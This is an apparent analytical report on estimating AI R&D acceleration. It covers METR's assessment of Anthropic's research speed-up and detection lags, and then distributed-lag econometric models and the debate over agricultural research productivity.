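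nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that was still active in November 2026, offers an explanation based on timing. Scores for the best models in the public ECI began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and nostalgebraist attributes this almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. This would fit METR's own warning that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It would also help explain the figure of 1.4, because a pooled baseline would already contain OpenAI's acceleration. One difficulty is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the argument requires the larger gains to have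 come well after the first use of the method.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The lags discussed in the last section support its view of late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could have sped up work on later models but hardly its own development. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) makes a similar point about Mythos, a larger family of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026, and adds that researchers need time to learn what a new model is good for.

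### What the unreleased models added

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that data from public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after it. Such a jump might come from training a bigger model and need not happen again. Anthropic's unreleased models kept scoring above the old trend, which made a lasting increase in the rate of progress more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, they also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to METR's 1.9.

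dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found the case less clear-cut. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, equivalent to about three weeks of recent progress. dprkay takes them to be versions of the same pretrained models, in which case they add little independent evidence. A jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the scores well. If the faster slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69. On these readings progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's main estimate, and part of the improvement was a one-off.

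The public can't settle the matter because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists algorithmic progress estimates, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help competitors move faster. The published text redacts one researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration, revealing only that it is a factor other than AI.

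These gaps matter a good deal for estimates of r. AECI scores rise with training compute as well as with better software. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, but readers cannot subtract the contribution of compute themselves. Cotra reasons that if better software alone doubled the pace of capability gains, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That calculation depends on her assumption about how much of the earlier progress came from compute. The report also does not break the acceleration down by stage of training, so readers cannot tell whether it began in reinforcement learning or in pretraining, which has longer lags.

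### How long an acceleration can go unseen

dprkay puts the recent slope of METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. Imagine a laboratory whose finished models improve by 15 points a year until 1 January and by 30 a year from then on. It finishes a model every four months and releases each one two months later.

| Finished | Released | Points above the old trend |
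|---|---|---|
| End of April | End of June | 5 |
| End of August | End of October | 10 |
| End of December | End of February | 15 |

The public sees the first sign at the end of June, six months after the change. But a single model 5 points above the trend could be a one-off jump. If so, the next model should also be 5 points above the old trend, whereas a lasting acceleration would put it 10 points above. The public therefore gets the first evidence that distinguishes the two at the end of October, ten months after the change. If the scores are noisy, it may have to wait for the third model, fourteen months after the change. Employees see each result two months sooner and can test unfinished models in between.

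These lags are measured from the date when finished models start improving faster. Any increase in the pace of research happens earlier. If that increase takes six months to affect a finished model, the public's lag is sixteen months from the increase, rather than ten.

Real releases are harder to interpret because companies sell models of different sizes. In spring 2026, Mythos scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, and then Opus 4.7, from a smaller family, matched the trend again. An observer could have read the two results as a lasting acceleration, a benefit of size, or noise. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves and comparing how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. This method guards against reading too much into past data, but it reveals little about a change that has appeared in only a few models so far.

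Anthropic had more information but was also slow to report an acceleration of this size. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February report on the risks of automated research for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR also recommended evidence that would give earlier warning. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators.

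Timing matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for acceleration. In Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed their early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July and more than a year after the faster trend in METR's analysis began.

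Outsiders had expected less, and Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published a broader update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which again covered only public models. They warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so it may take even longer to detect the next change in pace from public releases.

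## Distributed-lag models of research

Research done in one month can improve models released at several later dates, because some ideas go into the next model and others aren't used until a larger training run. A single fixed lag therefore can't match research to its results, even when every date is accurate. Economists handle this with a distributed-lag model, in which effort in one period affects outcomes over many later periods. They developed most of these models for farming and manufacturing, where delays last years or decades, but the same algebra also works for delays of months.

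### The knowledge stock

The usual starting point is a knowledge stock, a weighted sum of past research effort:

K(t) = w(0) × R(t) + w(1) × R(t−1) + w(2) × R(t−2) + … = Σ w(n) × R(t−n)

R(t) is the research effort in period t, written I(t) in the idea production function. The lag weight w(n) determines how much the effort of n periods ago adds to the current knowledge stock. Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for lags of zero, one and two years, and a laboratory's effort was 100 units in 2024, 200 in 2025 and 400 in 2026. Its knowledge stock in 2026 is 0.2 × 400 + 0.5 × 200 + 0.3 × 100, or 210. The 2025 research contributes 100 to the stock and the 2026 research contributes 80, although the laboratory did twice as much research in 2026.

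The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey explain in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (2022) that w(n) is also what a unit of research done today will add to the stock n periods from now. Analysts usually apply the same set of weights in every period, which assumes that a unit of effort is as productive in one decade as in another. They then relate productivity, A, to the stock, K, by A = c × K^η, where η (eta) is roughly the percentage by which productivity rises when the stock rises by 1%.

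In *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, first published in 1979, Griliches (1998) expected a large firm's combined lag weights to form a rather flat bell shape, because the firm has many projects at different stages. For commercial research, he put the peak at three to five years, with little benefit left to the firm after ten. He also noted that a simple weighted sum rules out diminishing returns within a year, because doubling a year's spending always doubles its contribution. In the idea production function, that would mean setting λ to 1.

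### Six standard shapes

A lag of up to five years has 21 weights in quarterly data. Separate estimates of so many weights tend to have large errors, according to *Dynamic Regressions*, a set of econometrics lecture notes. Analysts therefore choose a shape for the weights that depends on a few parameters.

The simplest is a single fixed delay of g periods, where w(g) is 1 and every other weight is 0:

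K(t) = R(t−g)

The fixed-lag model has one parameter, g, the time between research and its payoff. Alston and Pardey cite 6.5 years as a mid-range estimate for research across the economy. The model's weakness is that it assumes the same lag for every project. If g were twelve months, a small change to reinforcement learning and a new architecture would both pay off after exactly twelve months.

Geometric weights, named after the economist L. M. Koyck, are highest at the start and shrink by a constant proportion δ (delta) each period:

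w(n) = (1−δ)^n

The geometric-decay model has one parameter, the depreciation rate δ. The research stock K(t) is a sum of current and past research effort, with each period's effort R weighted less as it ages. Subtracting (1−δ) × K(t−1) from K(t) cancels every term except R(t). That leaves K(t) = (1−δ)K(t−1) + R(t), so an analyst needs only the previous stock and the latest effort. The drawback is that the model gives research its largest effect in the period when it takes place, before anyone could have tested or adopted the result. Alston and colleagues compare these weights to the benefits of owning a car, which is at its best when new. They think research is more like an orchard, which bears little fruit for the first few years.

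Shirley Almon introduced polynomial weights in 1965, in a study of how long companies take to spend money they have set aside for investment:

w(n) = c₀ + c₁n + c₂n² + … + c_p n^p, for n from 0 to k

Pollock's *The Almon Lag* shows how fitting the weights to a polynomial of degree p replaces k + 1 separate weights, where k is the longest lag, with p + 1 coefficients. A quadratic curve, which can rise and then fall, would describe the 21 quarterly weights with three numbers. But the analyst first has to choose k and p, and the encyclopedia entry *Lags, Distributed* points out that there is no real guidance for either. The curve can also fall below zero, which would imply that research makes software worse at some delays.

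A trapezoid is zero until date n₁, rises in a straight line until n₂, stays level until n₃ and falls in a straight line to zero at n₄:

w(n) = h(n−n₁)/(n₂−n₁) while rising, h while level, and h(n₄−n)/(n₄−n₃) while falling

A trapezoidal lag has four dates as its parameters, which mark when the weights start to rise, level off, start to fall and reach zero. The height h follows if the weights have to sum to 1. This shape can arise in AI research. Suppose a project takes 12 months of steady effort. Its result then waits up to 6 months for the next training run, with every wait equally likely, and training, release and scoring take another 6 months. The delay between a day's work and the measured gain is then between 6 and 24 months. The weights rise from month 6 to month 12, stay level until month 18 and fall to zero at month 24. The weights for real delays have no such sharp corners. Few data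 sets are good enough to estimate the four dates, so analysts usually assume them. The economists Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson used a 35-year trapezoid for American farm research.

The gamma curve is smoother:

w(n) = (n+1)^a × b^n / S

S is the sum of the unscaled weights, so the scaled weights add up to 1. The first factor grows with n and the second shrinks, so the weights rise to a peak near n = −a/ln(b) − 1 and then decline. With a = 9 and b = 0.7, for example, the peak comes after about 24 years. When a is 0, the curve is geometric. The curve has two parameters, and analysts usually set the weights to zero after a cut-off. In *Knowledge productivity and the returns to agricultural research*, Andersen recommends the gamma curve for its flexibility. But very different pairs of a and b can fit a data set about equally well. Analysts often try a grid of values and keep the pair that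 fits best, as one group did with 64 combinations for American farming.

The perpetual inventory with a gestation lag combines a fixed delay with geometric decline:

K(t) = (1−δ)K(t−1) + R(t−g)

The weights are zero until the gestation lag, g, has passed and (1−δ)^(n−g) from then on, so the model has two parameters. This is the standard model for industrial research, although most analysts leave out the lag. Alston and Pardey describe 1,464 estimates of the returns to industrial research, of which 88% had no gestation lag and 64% set δ at 15% a year. Even with the lag, the full effect arrives in a single step. The analyst also has to guess how large the stock was when the data begin.

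The table below shows how three of these shapes spread the effect of 100 units of research, all done in one quarter, over time. Each set of weights sums to 1 and has an average delay of three quarters. The geometric weights shrink by 25% a quarter, and the gamma weights use a = 3 and b = 0.368.

| Quarters after the research | Single delay | Geometric | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 6 |
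| 1 | 0 | 19 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 | 22 |
| 3 | 100 | 11 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 or more | 0 | 10 | 3 |

By the end of quarter 2, the research has had 58% of its total effect under the geometric weights, slightly less than half under the gamma weights, and none under the single delay. An analyst can therefore predict little about the first few quarters from an average delay.

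### Lag weights in the idea production function

To add a lag to the idea production function, replace current effort I(t) with a weighted average of current and past effort, E(t):

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ, where E(t) = Σ w(n) × I(t−n)

The weights should sum to 1. Then E equals I whenever effort has been constant for long enough, and θ keeps its usual meaning.

The laboratory in the last section averaged 200, 300 and 600 researchers in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and doubled its efficiency in 2026. Its r was 1 if the analyst used staff growth in 2026, and 1.7 if the analyst used staff growth in 2025. If instead a third of the researchers' effect on efficiency comes in the same year and two thirds in the next, E is 233 for 2025 and 400 for 2026, a rise of 71%, and r is about 1.3.

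The formula for E also shows why timing makes no difference to r when effort has always grown at a constant rate g_I. In that case I(t−n) = I(t) × e^(−g_I × n), and so

E(t) = I(t) × Σ w(n) × e^(−g_I × n)

The sum is a constant, so E grows as fast as I. This leaves r equal to g_A/g_I and changes only θ. At Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.15 a year for OpenAI, a one-year delay makes E 32% of current effort. If λ is 1, θ has to be about three times as large to produce the same progress.

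When λ is not 1, the result depends on whether the analyst applies the exponent before or after averaging effort across periods. Applying λ to each period's effort first is more accurate, because the duplication behind an exponent below 1 depends on how many people were working in each period. With λ = 0.5 and two equally weighted periods of 100 and 400 units, this gives (10 + 20)/2, or 15. Averaging first gives the square root of 250, or about 15.8.

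The A^(−β) term arguably needs a lag too. How hard it is to find an improvement depends on what researchers already knew when they were looking for it, rather than on how good the software is when the result finally reaches a model. A version with both changes is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × Σ w(n) × A(t−n)^(−β) × I(t−n)^λ

The available data are too poor to distinguish these versions, but the choice could matter in a projection where efficiency rises several-fold within one lag.

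### Delay and obsolescence

In a knowledge stock, weights that fall as the lag grows mean that old research has lost some of its value. In the idea production function, E determines the growth of efficiency and past gains stay in A forever, so falling weights mean only that less of the gain arrives at longer lags.

Copying weights from one to the other is therefore a mistake. Geometric weights with δ at 15% a year describe knowledge that takes effect at once and then fades. If an analyst scales them to sum to 1 and uses them to calculate E, the calculation treats the same research as adding new gains for many years, with an average delay of 5.7 years. When nothing fades, the correct stock weights are the running total of the shares of the gain that arrive after each delay. The gamma column of the table would give stock weights of 6, 24, 47 and 66, rising to 100 and staying there.

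If every past unit of effort has a weight of 1, the knowledge stock is simply cumulative effort, and the two models nearly coincide. With λ = 1, the idea production function can be rearranged as

d(A^β)/dt = β × θ × I

A^β therefore rises in proportion to cumulative effort. Once efficiency is far above its starting level, A is roughly proportional to K^(1/β), so the exponent η is 1/β, which equals r when λ is 1. In that case, r measures how efficiency responds to a research stock that does not depreciate.

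Most research-stock models assume that old research loses value over time. Alston and Pardey show that if research stays constant, the stock eventually settles at R/δ, where R is the research done each period and δ is the depreciation rate. New research then only replaces what is lost, and productivity stops growing. In the idea production function, by contrast, growth under constant effort keeps slowing but never stops.

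Bitzer and Stephan (2002), in *A Schumpeter-inspired Approach to the Construction of R&D Capital Stocks*, object to a constant rate of fading because it implies that humanity would return to the Stone Age if research stopped. They argue that knowledge becomes obsolete only when something better displaces it. In their model each unit of research adds one unit of knowledge immediately and, after k years, removes φ units of older knowledge:

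K(t) = Σ R(t−n) over all n ≥ 0, minus φ × Σ R(t−n) over n ≥ k

If research stops, the stock of knowledge falls, then levels off above zero. With k set to two years, data on manufacturing in 12 countries from 1975 to 1997 give an estimate for φ of about 0.94. That would mean only about 6% of new knowledge adds to the old rather than replacing it. The estimate deserves little weight, since values between 0.80 and 0.95 gave much the same results in later regressions.

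New methods often replace old ones in AI as well, as when transformers replaced LSTMs and the Chinchilla rule replaced Kaplan's. But frontier efficiency does not fall when this happens. If one method cuts the compute a model needs by a factor of 1.5, and a later method that cannot be combined with it cuts compute by a factor of 2, a developer who switches gains a further factor of about 1.33. That is less than the new method would have brought by itself, and β already captures this kind of diminishing return, so adding a depreciation rate would count some of it twice. Assuming that gains last is therefore a better starting point for frontier efficiency.

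Fading weights are better suited to estimating how much worse today's software would be if a given year's research had never happened. It may be no worse if researchers would soon have found a better method anyway, but an earlier method keeps contributing if later ones build on it, as Moonshot's optimizer for Kimi K2 built on Muon.

It also makes sense to model the value of research to a single company as fading over time. Griliches points out that a firm's knowledge becomes less valuable to the firm when competitors copy it, although society loses nothing. An AI laboratory's lead may disappear within months while the whole field keeps the gain, so the 15% annual depreciation rate common in studies of industrial firms is probably too high for AI software as a whole.

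Some knowledge of AI software does lose value. Engineers may have to rewrite code tuned for one generation of chips when the next arrives, to keep the efficiency they had. Wheat breeders do similar maintenance when they develop new varieties to keep yields from falling as diseases evolve. But such maintenance is probably a small part of what AI researchers do.

Recent data can hardly show how fast the contribution of past AI research fades, because effort has grown so quickly that most of it is new. If effort triples every year, the accumulated stock of research effort is 1.5 times the latest year's effort with no fading, and 1.4 times if the stock fades by 15% a year. Either way, the stock triples every year. The two stocks would diverge only if effort grew much more slowly, which is also when the assumed rate of fading would matter most for a forecast.

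### Why the weights are hard to estimate

When effort grows at a constant rate, the lag cannot be estimated from any amount of data. If effort triples every year, for example, a weight of 1 on this year's effort gives the same stock as a weight of 3 on last year's, or 9 on effort two years ago. Statisticians call inputs that move together like this collinear.

Real research effort is often only slightly less regular. If this year's and last year's effort have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each estimated weight is higher than it would be without the correlation by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. An analyst would need about 50 times as many observations to get the same precision. Alston and colleagues report that, for this reason, separate estimates of each year's weight are unstable and imprecise. Andersen calls the statistical evidence on the shape of research lags especially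 weak. He adds that the knowledge stock is usually so smooth that including a time trend in the equation makes the estimated effect of research statistically insignificant.

Estimating the lag requires uneven changes in research effort. If a laboratory doubled its research effort overnight and changed nothing else, the lag weights could be estimated from the later rise in its rate of progress. The hiring boom after ChatGPT was a large change, but it was spread over several years, during which developers also increased training compute and turned to reasoning models. An analyst could therefore attribute the same acceleration to recent hiring with a short lag, earlier hiring with a long lag, or other causes.

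Griliches suggests using data on individual firms, whose research spending varies more than an industry's total. AI laboratories have expanded at different times, so comparing them could help estimate the lags. But they borrow one another's ideas, so a gain at one may be the delayed result of work at another. Griliches warns that firm-level data mostly show the benefits to the firm itself.

### Griliches's advice and its danger

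Griliches concluded that analysts should generally choose the form of the lag based on prior knowledge instead of expecting the data to determine it.

A well-fitting model can seem to confirm an assumption that the data barely tested. Alston and Pardey compare several lags fitted to the same data on American farming. The sum of squared errors was 0.073 for a trapezoid, 0.074 for a gamma curve that peaks after more than a decade, and 0.078 for geometric weights that peak immediately and shrink by 15% a year. The fits were almost equally good, but the estimated effect of the knowledge stock was a third lower with the geometric weights than with the gamma curve. Alston and Pardey reject the geometric weights mainly because detailed histories of crops and machinery show that farm research takes years to have an effect. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, also reject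 them, based partly on similar evidence and partly on statistical tests.

That is a sensible use of prior knowledge, but analysts can easily follow convention instead. Griliches wrote in 1992 that research could not plausibly have almost immediate effects, yet Alston and Pardey note that thirty years later most industrial studies still assumed it did.

For AI, prior knowledge limits which lag weights are plausible. An idea for pretraining cannot improve a public score until a training run has finished, which rules out weights that peak immediately. The longest plausible lag is much less certain, because the best-documented histories are of ideas that succeeded. AI agents are also speeding up some stages of research and not others, so weights that suited 2023 may be wrong for 2026.

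### What a short AI series could support

Ho and Whitfill have only four annual figures for OpenAI's research effort, which is barely enough to estimate the three parameters of the idea production function and too few to estimate a lag as well. Interpolating quarterly headcounts from the annual ones would add no information.

Estimating a lag also requires data on effort from before the period under study. Griliches and Pakes (1980), in *The Estimation of Distributed Lags in Short Panels*, explain that an analyst with a short series must make an assumption about this earlier effort before estimating any lag. Fast growth makes the problem less serious for AI than for most industries. Bitzer and Stephan assumed that research had grown by 2.5% a year before their data began. If research fades by 10% a year, the initial stock is 8.2 times the first year's research, almost all of it unobserved.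 If effort had instead tripled every year, the initial stock would be only 1.4 times the first year's research.

Estimates from somewhat longer series have also proved unreliable. Griliches describes a 1975 study of NASA research that used a distributed lag and 14 to 18 years of data. It found returns of about 40% a year, but small changes in procedure altered the results substantially.

Erdil and colleagues found that in many of the fields they consider, no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Data this weak also cannot show how long research takes to have an effect.

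Stockfish looks more promising, with frequent measurements over eleven years, but its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers adopted neural-network methods. A jump that large can dominate the estimate, because any lag that lines it up with an earlier burst of effort will appear to fit. Records of work on Stockfish would also leave out the original research on the key technique, which Yu Nasu had introduced two years earlier in computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

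With data like these, an analyst can reasonably do little more than choose a simple shape for the lag distribution, based on what is known about the stages of development, and calculate r for several average delays, such as 0, 6, 12 and 18 months. The range of results would show how much the conclusion depends on the assumed delay. Reinforcement learning and pretraining should have separate lags if the data allow it, because reinforcement learning ideas can reach users much sooner.

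A laboratory could do better with its own records. Monthly logs of experiment compute, combined with efficiency measurements from before each release, might be enough to estimate an average delay, especially if experiment compute had risen or fallen abruptly. OpenAI abruptly paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, but the pause was probably too short to visibly affect models released months apart.

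## What lags changed in the study of agricultural research

Farm research is the best-documented case in which the choice of lag changed a conclusion about research productivity. American records of public spending on farm research go back to 1890, and economists have traced many crops and machines from the first experiments to widespread use. Yet economists using much the same data disagree about whether farm researchers are becoming less productive, partly because they disagree about how long research takes to produce benefits.

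### Growth per researcher

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. If a thousand researchers raised crop yields by 2% a year in 1970 and four thousand do so today, research productivity has fallen by a factor of four. In the idea production function with λ = 1, research productivity equals θ × A^(−β). It stays constant only if β is 0, as many models of economic growth assume, and Bloom and colleagues test that assumption.

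Research effort is measured in "effective researchers", which is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. The OECD describes this as the number of scientists a budget could employ if it paid for nothing else. In the American economy as a whole, the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of about 42. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

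This ratio, research productivity, can fall even when r, the returns to research, is above 1. It fell for both computer chips and the main American crops. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 6.8%, so r was about 5. Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year while effort grew by 4.5% to 7.9%, so r was only 0.2 to 0.3.

The crop figures come from a working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), which covers 1969 to 2009. Each number below is the factor by which a quantity changed.

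| Crop | Rise in effort on seeds | Fall in research productivity, seed research only | Fall in research productivity, including crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0 | 52.2 | 12.0 |
| Soybeans | 23.4 | 18.7 | 5.8 |
| Cotton | 10.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 (a rise) |
| Wheat | 6.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |

The results depend on what counts as research as well as on timing. Including work on pesticides and herbicides shrinks the decline for corn by more than a factor of four and turns the decline for cotton into a rise.

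Bloom and colleagues allow little time for research to take effect. For the whole economy, they compare each decade's growth with research in the same decade. For crops, they compare each year's research with average yield growth over the following five years, and the 2020 version does the same for agriculture as a whole. Alston and Pardey interpret this as an implicit five-year lag. But the five-year window starts right after the research, so the average lag is closer to two and a half years.

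### How long farm research takes

Plant breeders need much longer than two and a half years. They cross parent plants, grow the offspring, select the best, test them in several places and then multiply the seed for sale. Alston and colleagues estimate that this takes five to ten years or more. Farmers then take another five to ten years to adopt the variety, because each has to learn whether it suits local soil and weather. The benefits typically peak 15 to 25 years after the research began and last at least another decade.

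Statistical studies give similar figures. A study that Alston and Pardey helped conduct tested lags of various lengths using data on farm productivity in individual American states from 1949 to 2002. The results favoured a lag of 35 to 50 years, with a peak around year 24. The economist Jean-Paul Chavas, quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison's agricultural college, says the effect of private research spending peaks after five to ten years, whereas public spending has its main effect after 15 to 25. Companies presumably choose projects that are closer to sale.

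Two lag models have become standard for American agriculture. One is Huffman and Evenson's 35-year trapezoid, in which the weights reach their maximum after nine years, stay there for six and then decline for twenty. The other is a 50-year gamma curve.

### The objection

Alston and Pardey object that Bloom and colleagues assume research affects productivity immediately and forever. They also define constant research productivity differently, as lag weights that stay the same from one decade to the next.

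Under that definition, growth per researcher can fall even though research is as productive as ever. Suppose research effort and the knowledge stock both grow by 3% a year, and a 1% larger stock raises farm productivity by 0.3%. Farm productivity then grows by 0.9% a year indefinitely. After about 23 years, the number of researchers has doubled but the growth rate is the same, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it has halved, even though the lag weights have not changed.

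But this example would work equally well without a lag. It depends on the exponent of 0.3, so doubling the stock raises productivity by 23%, and another 23% requires doubling it again. Bloom and colleagues would describe this as ideas getting harder to find. If knowledge does not depreciate and λ is 1, an exponent of 0.3 corresponds to a β of about 3.3, far above zero, the value they reject.

Much of the dispute is therefore about wording. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Alston and Pardey say they would have objected much less to a paper that addressed only that question.

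The lag matters more for explaining a slowdown. Yields of the main American grain crops grew markedly more slowly after 1990 than in the preceding four decades. Growth in research spending had slowed from the mid-1970s, and Alston and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the later slowdown in productivity. The dates fit a lag of 15 to 25 years. Because spending was still rising, an analyst who assumed no lag would instead suspect that researchers had become less effective.

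Suppose research grew by 4% a year until 1975 and by 1% afterwards, with a single lag of 20 years and the same exponent of 0.3. Productivity would grow by 1.2% a year until 1995 and by 0.3% after that. An analyst who ignored the lag would look for something that went wrong with research in 1995, although research growth had slowed in 1975.

### Eight models of the same data

The last section compared three lag models of American farming. They belong to a set of eight that Wang and colleagues fitted in a draft and Alston and Pardey reproduce. Each model also includes a time trend. The elasticity below is the exponent η on the knowledge stock, and a smaller sum of squared errors means a closer fit.

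| Lag model | Largest effect | Elasticity | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | About year 12 | 0.307 | 0.074 |
| Gamma | About year 17 | 0.304 | 0.083 |
| Gamma (two versions) | About year 24 | 0.247; 0.235 | 0.096; 0.098 |
| Trapezoid | Years 9 to 15 | 0.299 | 0.073 |
| Geometric, shrinking 10% a year | At once | 0.227 | 0.077 |
| Geometric, shrinking 15% a year | At once | 0.205 | 0.078 |
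| No lag, permanent effect | At once | −0.115 | 0.100 |

The first seven elasticities are similar, ranging from about 0.2 to 0.3. Their standard errors are 0.08 to 0.10, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Farm research grew fairly smoothly, so any reasonable set of weights produces a smoothly rising knowledge stock. But models that fit the past about equally well can imply very different timing. If a government permanently raises research spending, the stock reaches 80% of its eventual increase after ten years in the geometric model that shrinks by 15% a year, but only 21% in the gamma model that peaks around year 12. The choice between them would change the advice to a minister who wants results within a decade.

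Revising the study changed the estimate about as much as changing the lag did. Wang and colleagues preferred a gamma curve in every version, but their preferred elasticity fell from 0.31 in the draft to 0.28 in a later working paper and 0.21 in the version published in 2025. The estimated benefit from an extra dollar of research fell from $23 to $18 between the last two versions.

The elasticity in the no-lag model has the wrong sign, since a negative value would mean that research makes farms less productive. Alston and Pardey treat this as strong evidence against Bloom and colleagues, and call the coefficient statistically significant. But the coefficient is only 1.9 times its standard error, which is borderline, and their table does not mark it as significant. The time trend may also be absorbing the effect of research. In the no-lag model, the trend accounts for productivity growth of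 2.3% a year, compared with 0.8% to 1.3% in the other models.

A more serious problem is that the no-lag model differs from the others in more than its timing. It makes the logarithm of productivity rise in proportion to accumulated research, as it would if research productivity were constant and β were 0. Bloom and colleagues reject that assumption, so the model's poor performance is consistent with their conclusion. The model also does not fit much worse than the gamma curves that peak around year 24, the timing that the earlier study of individual states had favoured.

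### New varieties of wheat

Alston and Pardey also offer more direct evidence from wheat breeding. They count the varieties that farmers have used for three years or less and divide by three to get an annual rate. American farmers took up about four new varieties a year in the 1920s and eight by the mid-1950s. The rate was between 20 and 30 from 1985 to 2004 and reached about 70 by the mid-2010s. Breeders have been able to apply for legal protection of new varieties since the early 1970s, and the number of applications has followed a similar path in recent decades.

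The number of wheat-breeding scientists stayed near 200 from 1970 to 2017, and annual spending, adjusted for inflation, rose from less than $100 million to about $135 million. The knowledge stock grew much more, rising nearly fivefold from $22 million to $106 million, because the long lag gives weight to spending before 1970, which was much lower.

The results depend on which input and output Alston and Pardey use. Relative to the knowledge stock, the number of new varieties fell until the early 1990s, held steady until about 2000 and then rose. Applications for protection held steady relative to the stock until the early 1990s and then rose. Both outputs did better relative to current spending or the number of scientists than relative to the stock.

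Allowing for the lag therefore weakens the case that wheat research has stayed productive, because its productivity looks worse with the stock Alston and Pardey prefer than with the same-period measures they criticise. Their result differs from Bloom and colleagues' mainly because Alston and Pardey count varieties instead of measuring growth in yields. The size of the stock in 1970 is also uncertain, since they had to infer earlier spending on wheat research from spending on all farm research.

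The number of new varieties is a debatable measure of ideas. Between the mid-1950s and the mid-2010s, the annual number of new varieties rose about ninefold while percentage yield growth slowed. Each new variety must therefore have added less to national yields, on average, than before, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find.

One argument for counting varieties is that breeders do useful work that does not raise yields, such as maintaining disease resistance and adapting varieties to particular places. The average age of the varieties in American fields fell from 16 years in 1960 to about 9 in 2019, which suggests that farmers found the newer ones worth buying. The number of genetically distinct varieties has also risen, so breeders are not simply selling the same plant under more names.

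### What survives the objection

Alston and Pardey do not dispute that growth per unit of research effort has fallen. They repeated the calculation of growth per researcher for the whole economy with their own data and found a fall by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005, close to the factor of 42 that Bloom and colleagues report.

A longer lag would not remove such a decline either. If research effort had grown steadily at 4.3% a year, its average rate in the American economy, effort 24 years ago would have been about 36% of today's. Using the earlier figure would make the ratio 2.8 times as high in every year, but the ratio would fall just as fast. Actual effort grew less evenly, so the lag would change the path somewhat. The decline would disappear only if research effort had stopped growing decades before the period under study.

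Some of the decline comes from measuring progress in percentages. Clancy, in *Is Technological Progress Slowing?*, points out that corn yields have grown by a roughly constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. An extra two bushels an acre is 3.3% of a yield of 60 bushels but only 1.2% of a yield of 170. If the annual gain in bushels stayed constant while effort on corn seed rose 23-fold, the gain per researcher fell by a factor of 23, which is still a large fall but smaller than the factor of 52 in the table. Bloom and colleagues also find a decline in new medicines, where they count the drugs that American regulators approve each year instead of using percentages. Approvals per unit of research fell by a factor of five between 1970 and 2014.

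Alston and Pardey also cite a review of 492 studies in which Rao, Hurley and Pardey concluded that the rate of return to farm research is as high as ever. This is good evidence that the research is still worth paying for, but it does not contradict Bloom and colleagues. A rate of return compares the value of the gains with their cost, and a 1% gain is worth twice as much in an industry that produces twice as much. If an industry's output has doubled, research can therefore need twice as many people for each percentage point of growth and still earn the same rate of return.

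The objection does succeed against one reading of the ratio, that farm researchers have become worse at producing useful results. It also shows that the ratio is a poor guide to when research changed. In the terms used for AI, Alston and Pardey give good reasons to doubt the timing in a same-period estimate, but little reason to think that β is zero.

### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters could copy the farm economists' method of tracing particular innovations from first experiments to widespread use and ruling out lag shapes that conflict with those histories. They would need to collect internal dates for many AI ideas, including those that failed.

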